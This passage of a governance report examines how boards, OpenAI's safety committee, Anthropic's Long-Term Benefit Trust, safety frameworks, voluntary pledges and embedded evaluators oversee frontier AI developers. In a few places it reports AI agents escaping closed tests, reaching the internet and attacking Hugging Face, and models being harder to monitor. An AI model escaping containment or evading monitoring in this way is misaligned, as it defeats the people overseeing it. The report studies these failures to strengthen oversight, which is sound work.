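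It has a strong interest in doing so whether or not the dismissals were fair. Korbak had worked on why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and he and Balesni both helped investigate the company's worst known safety failure. Directors depend on people like them for information about such problems that doesn't come through management. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work with board members and top executives, so some staff could evidently speak to directors directly. Others may be less willing to try if they believe that three colleagues lost their jobs over similar conversations.

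The former employees asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They also asked it not to develop models that are even harder to monitor, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. The committee could act on the last two requests without any new legal power. For example, it could ask to approve the rules on outside contact, or treat readable reasoning as a condition of release.

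### A brake on releases, or a review that comes too late?

It is reasonable to think that the committee does restrain OpenAI, but in ways outsiders rarely see. Companies don't normally announce that directors have delayed a product, and Kolter's two delays became public only because of a lawsuit. Managers who know that the committee will ask for data will tend to fix problems before the final review, so a successful committee will leave little evidence of its influence. OpenAI did slow down and cancel a release in 2026. Its July briefings to the committee covered controls on internal research, so the committee doesn't only consider launches.

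The opposing argument is that a committee would miss earlier risks if it first heard of a model shortly before launch, at what Kolter calls the "final review". By then, the company has trained the model, tested it and often used it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, and the behavior behind the attack had developed in training. OpenAI accepts that the danger begins this early, since its own framework requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical.

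The evidence favours the first view for releases, since Kolter's testimony is direct and no one has contradicted it. The second view is more convincing for training and internal use. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and its largest training run on 28 August, and it has not reported that the committee approved either decision. In August and September it was trying to persuade the public that it had become more careful, and saying that independent directors had examined the restart would have helped. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that their role was small, though OpenAI may simply treat the committee's discussions as confidential.

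The company's first annual report on its mission could settle some of this. The report was due by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September. The group asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee learned of the earlier failures to contain its models, what the committee did about them, when it had delayed releases, and what staff it had. The company may leave all of this out, but dates and a staff count would reveal no trade secrets, and the dates would show whether the committee learned of the break-outs before Hugging Face did.

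## Anthropic's trust and the boards of other AI developers

OpenAI's committee can hold back a particular model. Anthropic's main safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is less direct, because its trustees choose most of the company's directors but have no say over individual releases. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so the trust now has to work alongside public investors.

### How the trust elects a majority of the board

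Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but nothing forces them to, and shareholders normally decide who the directors are. Anthropic's answer was to add the trust, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The trust's influence reaches a model in four steps:

1. The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
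2. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no financial value. Class T lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.
3. The board appoints the chief executive and supervises management.
4. Management decides how to train, test and release models.

The trustees own no Anthropic shares. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

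Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to go public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees made a career in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Trustees need to recognise which board candidates could challenge managers about test results, though they don't need to interpret the results themselves.

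The trustees' independence also depends on personal choices. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for an executive post has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and a waiting period before trustees could take such posts would remove that reason.

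The trust's directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They had lost that majority by 7 October, because one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the directors are supposed to supervise, would break a tie.

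### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's filing divides its stock into five classes, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
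| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The co-founders keep their 50.1% of the vote however many shares they sell or give away. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. They lose the 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for outside shareholders to replace the board quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date.

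The filing warns, as Lichtenberg notes, that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to release models faster, but it also prevents investors who want more caution from outvoting the founders.

Anthropic's critics used to worry mostly about investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under terms Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. The one key difference it named was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The LessWrong post found no way in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation to override the trust without its consent, so any such provision must be in the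 trust agreement, which is not public.

Mowshowitz concluded that under the new structure, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This is better than leaving the power to investors if the founders and staff are likely to care more about the company's mission. But the trust is meant to check their work, and many of them own stock. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with their chief executive against the board, just before a share sale. Anthropic's employees might well do the same in a dispute over a valuable model.

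Amazon and Google still have influence, even though their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes. Microsoft also had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire Altman's staff did much to defeat the directors.

Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit against the public benefit. They now need only $2 million of stock to do so. Before the listing they needed 2% of the shares, which would be about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October. But shareholders who think Anthropic is too cautious can use the same right.

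### Choosing the directors compared with reviewing each release

The trust cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and replace directors who ignore them. To stop a dangerous launch that was a week away, the trustees would have to learn of the problem, agree to act and find new directors, and the new majority would then have to overrule management in time.

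The board is closer to release decisions, but its role in them has been limited. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether a model was safe enough to release. For models that needed a full assessment, they had to send their decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer also had to keep the board informed about serious breaches of the policy. Directors therefore had a chance to object, but the policy did not require management to wait for their response.

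Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its board now has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 the members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust elected both. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan runs a drug company, whose new drugs can't be sold until regulators have examined the evidence. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Frazier said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board. The committee may have real influence, but Anthropic has not publicly promised it the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has.

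Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider money. When deciding on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must still balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as giving the company "wiggle room".

The trust has two advantages over a committee that reviews releases. Its choice of directors can affect everything the company does, including training, internal use of models and the appointment of the chief executive. The trust is also more clearly separate from the board it appoints. None of Anthropic's trustees sits on the company's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors help run the company and can also dismiss its directors.

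The power to veto a launch and the power to appoint directors work best together. A committee with a veto is of little use if the people who appoint it want every launch to go ahead, and well-chosen directors can do little about a launch they hear about afterwards. OpenAI's weakness is in who appoints the committee, while Anthropic's is in what the committee can do.

Stock exchange rules do little to make Anthropic's board nominations committee independent. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. Her membership matters less than it would at another company, because the trust has the votes to fill most board seats with its own candidates.

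### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) all have large businesses besides AI models, so their directors have much else to discuss. Board committees with broader duties have mostly handled AI safety.

Of the four companies, Microsoft most clearly assigns responsible AI to a board committee. Its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee reviews the company's policies on the subject and advises directors and managers about them. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee and Meta's audit and risk oversight committee review major risks across the company, alongside their work on the accounts. These duties to review and advise are much weaker than a power to approve releases.

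SpaceX's clearest public commitment is its promise of an independent safety committee under the White House accord. Google and Meta made the same promise, but Microsoft did not sign the accord.

Company law puts less pressure on these boards than on Anthropic's. Delaware's duty to monitor is strictest when a risk could ruin a company with one main product, such as the ice cream maker Blue Bell, but Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so Delaware's rulings do not bind their directors.

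Some shareholders have tried to push boards to do more. In the United States, even fairly small shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, although most of these proposals are advisory. In 2024, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to make the company's audit and compliance committee explicitly responsible for AI. The board opposed it, and it failed.

Proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation won more support. About a fifth of the votes at Microsoft's December 2023 meeting backed one, as did about a sixth at both Alphabet and Meta in 2024. These votes are only a rough guide to how investors would vote on a safety committee, because the proposals concerned misinformation rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

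The totals at Alphabet and Meta also understate outside support. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. Weinberg noted that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. If these founders voted against the proposals, more than a third of the other votes at each company were in favour. Elon Musk also has extra votes at SpaceX, so a shareholder proposal there would probably fail without his support. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its board is the most exposed to a shareholder campaign.

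### What twelve safety frameworks promise about boards

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared developers' written promises. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

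Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies therefore need to develop fewer new practices to improve governance than to improve risk analysis, where copying the best practices would have earned only 39%.

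Only Naver and OpenAI scored well on oversight by a board-level risk committee, at 90% each. Anthropic scored highest on having a senior executive responsible for risk, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Three companies scored 25% for related roles, and the rest, including OpenAI, scored zero. SVB's collapse suggests that a company needs both a committee and a risk executive, because a committee without a strong risk officer depends on what other managers choose to tell it.

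The study grades documents, not conduct. Naver's 90% does not show that its board has ever refused a release, and Kolter's testimony about delayed models is better evidence of OpenAI's conduct than any score. The method can also miss safeguards that a company describes elsewhere. Microsoft scored 10% or less for board oversight, although a board committee reviewed responsible AI. The researchers acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so other experts might weight the criteria differently.

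### The case for internal auditors

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that examines whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to senior management.

The idea comes from a model that most listed companies use, which divides responsibility into three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and sell models, who remain responsible for the risks. The second would be the safety and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third would be internal auditors, who can judge the work independently because they don't run the tests or approve the launch.

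If a framework requires a model to pass a security test before release, the second line might run the test. An auditor would ask whether the test could have detected the danger, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the result, and whether the summary for the board matched the data. These questions would have been useful at SVB, where managers responded to failed tests by changing the assumptions.

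Schuett expects internal audit to help because auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has comparable evidence from AI developers.

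He also gives reasons for caution. Audits create friction, because engineers have to explain and document their work while competitors keep moving. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by controlling their budget and careers. And auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practices, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a good test looks like. A developer would need some auditors who understand how models behave, and those people could probably earn more by building models.

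The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. In many companies, internal auditors concentrate on finance, so a board that wants them to examine model safety has to say so.

### Getting facts past management

Directors can miss a danger because managers conceal it or don't understand it, and the two problems need different remedies. Murati's account of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo suggests concealment, or at least a misleading assurance. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders apparently did not understand what their staff had seen.

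To guard against concealment by managers, a committee needs a source of information whom they cannot punish. The head of internal audit could fill this role if the committee alone decided that person's appointment, pay and dismissal, and if the two met regularly without managers present. SVB's committee could dismiss the chief risk officer but had never met that officer alone, so this power gave it little information.

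Meta's board already has a version of this arrangement for privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, settled charges against the company, then called Facebook, for $5 billion. The FTC also required the company to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. Only that committee can remove the officers in charge of the privacy programme, and an outside assessor reports to it every quarter. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, and he faces penalties for a false certification.

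In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the settlement and cited weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation. The assessor hadn't prevented the weaknesses but had reported them to people outside management. The arrangement is also stronger than a voluntary one because Meta cannot cancel it without the government's agreement.

Managers can't report a danger they haven't recognised, even if they are honest. The committee therefore needs a short list of events that staff must report to it directly, whether or not anyone thinks they are serious. For an AI developer, these might include a model reaching the internet from a closed test, a model gaining administrator access, or a decision to restart a test after either event. Under such a rule, OpenAI's committee would have heard about the agents' internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging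 Face.

Someone has to read these reports within hours, and part-time directors can't do that reliably. The committee could hire a few staff or ask an outside evaluator to alert it directly. One such evaluator is METR, whose staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic. The committee's staff should also be able to inspect original test results and computer logs without asking the team that produced them, so that managers don't decide which evidence counts.

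The list would have to stay short. Dangerous-looking behaviour is common during tests designed to provoke it, and directors who receive alerts every day will soon stop reading them.

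## Voluntary pledges and company safety frameworks

Safety committees and internal auditors mostly judge a developer against rules the developer wrote. Some of these rules are pledges several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation. Others are in the safety frameworks each company writes. A company can usually drop or rewrite either kind without anyone's permission, so it may not keep a promise that becomes expensive.

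### Three rounds of pledges

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other American companies made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until laws covered much the same issues, but no agency was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

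At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific pledge. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the most recent round, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Japan's Sakana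 AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

Developers promised in Paris to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, whereas the California memorandum gives OpenAI's safety committee no explicit power to halt either activity. But the Paris text sets no conditions for a shutdown, so a company could keep the promise by building a mechanism it never uses. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signers agreed to share information about serious incidents.

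The declaration has no clause on breach, sets no deadlines or penalties, and creates no body to hear complaints. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. As with the White House accord of September 2026, a company that breaks its commitments mainly risks embarrassment. American law offers a partial remedy, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false claim about safety testing might qualify. However, the agency would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to allow testing "where appropriate".

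### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

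A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero by saying nothing about it. Companies have some reason not to disclose their defences, though they could publish an auditor's opinion without helping thieves. The scores are therefore a better measure of how far outsiders can check the promises than of how many the companies kept.

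The frameworks that followed the Seoul pledge are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, found that all 12 developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, even though the Seoul pledge had asked for this. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so they could continue without breaking a promise.

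### How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised on 15 April 2025, is more specific than most. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three AI capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
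|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
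| AI research | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches High capability in biology or hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access to trusted people. OpenAI must also tighten security while developing the model. High capability in AI research requires only the tighter security.

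At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. For all three abilities, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. The group uses its judgement to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, because a high test score doesn't automatically count as crossing it. The group can also ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. Staff also write a report on the ways the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent each one. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

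The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The group also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive or the chosen deputy decides. Management doesn't have to wait for the committee's agreement, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy required its board to approve changes. The California memorandum reduces this weakness by letting the committee demand safeguards that go beyond the framework.

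### Astra reached Critical before the update

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had good reason to, because the framework's appendix detailed safeguards only for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

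OpenAI had still not published an update to its framework when it rated Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September 2026, two days before releasing it. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising Astra's protections, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, when it should have been applying standards it had already set. The group also complained that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI may have kept that promise, since a review doesn't have to lead to a new version.

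OpenAI had acknowledged the underlying problem on 18 August, two weeks before it confirmed the rating. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September it maintained that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy the existing framework. It did not explain in these announcements why the release couldn't wait for the new version.

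Whether OpenAI broke its own rules is debatable. It had written that it expected to update the framework, which is weaker than a promise. The instruction to halt development is firmer, and OpenAI partly followed it by pausing the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It had described many of its new safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating, so it can argue that it had specified a Critical standard first. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, judged that Astra met it and released the model. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the result with.

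The framework did influence OpenAI, however. Because the company had written down a Critical threshold in advance, it had more reason to announce that a profitable model might have crossed that threshold, and to delay work on the model.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic loosened its promises before it reached the most demanding ones. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had such a framework. Under the policy, if a model passed a threshold, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company treated these safeguards as conditions for training and launching new models, and it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

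In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of its safety framework. To comply, it had developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It had left the fourth level and above largely undefined.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

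The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that using or stealing it would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and test its models more thoroughly. It could do all of this and still be unable to make that case.

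The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments, but the company will publicly grade its progress toward them. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, the measures against them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, but the models Anthropic had in February did not yet require this review.

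Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
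- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the higher levels of protection alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but gave it credit for admitting this instead of quietly breaking them later.

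The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reached a similar judgement in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought honesty about the limits was better than commitments Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

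Outsiders will probably learn more about Anthropic's models under the new policy, but they will find it harder to show that the company has broken a rule. Under the old policy, critics could at least ask whether Anthropic had a required safeguard. Now the company can publish an unfavourable report, explain why it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and go ahead.

### Why costly promises bend

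Anthropic described its difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a rule if all the others did but suffers if it follows the rule alone. The argument has five premises:

1. Strong safeguards cost money and time.
2. Competitors that have made no such promise, or don't keep it, avoid the cost.
3. A company that pays the cost alone falls behind. It loses revenue and, eventually, its ability to do leading safety research and influence others.
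4. Its restraint does little for public safety, because competitors release equally dangerous models anyway.
5. The company can change its promise whenever it likes.

If all five are true, even managers who care about safety will weaken a promise once it becomes expensive enough.

The first premise is well supported. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Costs vary, though, and Anthropic found it could introduce its third-level safeguards at a reasonable cost. The second premise is also plausible when companies as large as Google and Meta do not join a pledge that their competitors sign.

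There is less evidence for the third. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, yet it remained one of the leading developers. A company in that position can clearly delay for several weeks without falling behind. It might fall behind if it delayed for a year, but no leading developer has tried that.

The fourth premise is the most controversial. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and its conclusion is convenient for a company that earns money by continuing. A pause by a leading developer might also persuade governments to act, because a warning is more believable when it is costly to the company giving it. Anthropic relaxed its promise because it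 expected competitive pressure to make the promise unworkable, although it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen".

The fifth premise holds for most voluntary promises but not for everything OpenAI has promised. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but the nonprofit cannot end the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent.

Some developers' frameworks take competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but they still tie OpenAI's minimum standard to the conduct of a less careful company. SaferAI researchers warned that several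 developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

Conversely, Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such conditional promises can solve a collective action problem, because no company has to go first and bear the cost alone. But each company needs a reliable way to check what the others are doing, and companies' reports about themselves are weak evidence for a competitor deciding whether to give up revenue.

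### Speed, technical detail and a first draft of the law

Supporters of voluntary rules point out that companies can write them quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first version, while California took two years to pass a law requiring such documents. Companies can also correct mistakes faster than legislatures can. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026. However, such frequent changes may make it hard for outsiders to keep track of which promises still apply.

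Developers also know more than legislators about what their models can do and which safeguards work. Writing thresholds down can force a company to prepare for them, and Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers. The SaferAI researchers concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

Voluntary frameworks have also served as a model for legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act all draw on the idea that frontier developers should publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Governments could require such plans more easily because several companies had already written them. However, companies may promise less once breaking a promise can lead to a fine. To meet its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework,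 which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, and it does not present its own policy as a substitute for outside oversight. The third parties would decide which developers have to make a case that their systems are safe, and whether the case is good enough.

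## Outside evaluators and auditors admitted by agreement

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators can examine internal models, records and safety systems, in some cases much as employees do. They could give directors and the public an account of safety that does not come from management. OpenAI's directors lacked such an account in 2023. But each company admitted the evaluators by agreement and can decide how much they see.

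Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch problems like the one behind the Hugging Face incident and miss weaknesses in a company's monitoring and in how its staff respond to alerts. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's timeline of the incident supports the argument.

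In the first of two small early trials, in March 2026, one employee of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that those investigators could not run the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

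### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, citing the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. The company announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started. They have company computers and workspace, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.

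Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Under Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to pass this test easily, but it has a partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

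METR's first big report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

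Although the reason for these redactions was narrow, they leave readers having to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redactions had mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later exercise covered a more commercially sensitive subject, which explains some of the difference. But deeper access will probably often lead to more redaction, because evaluators who see more secrets can publish a smaller share of what they know.

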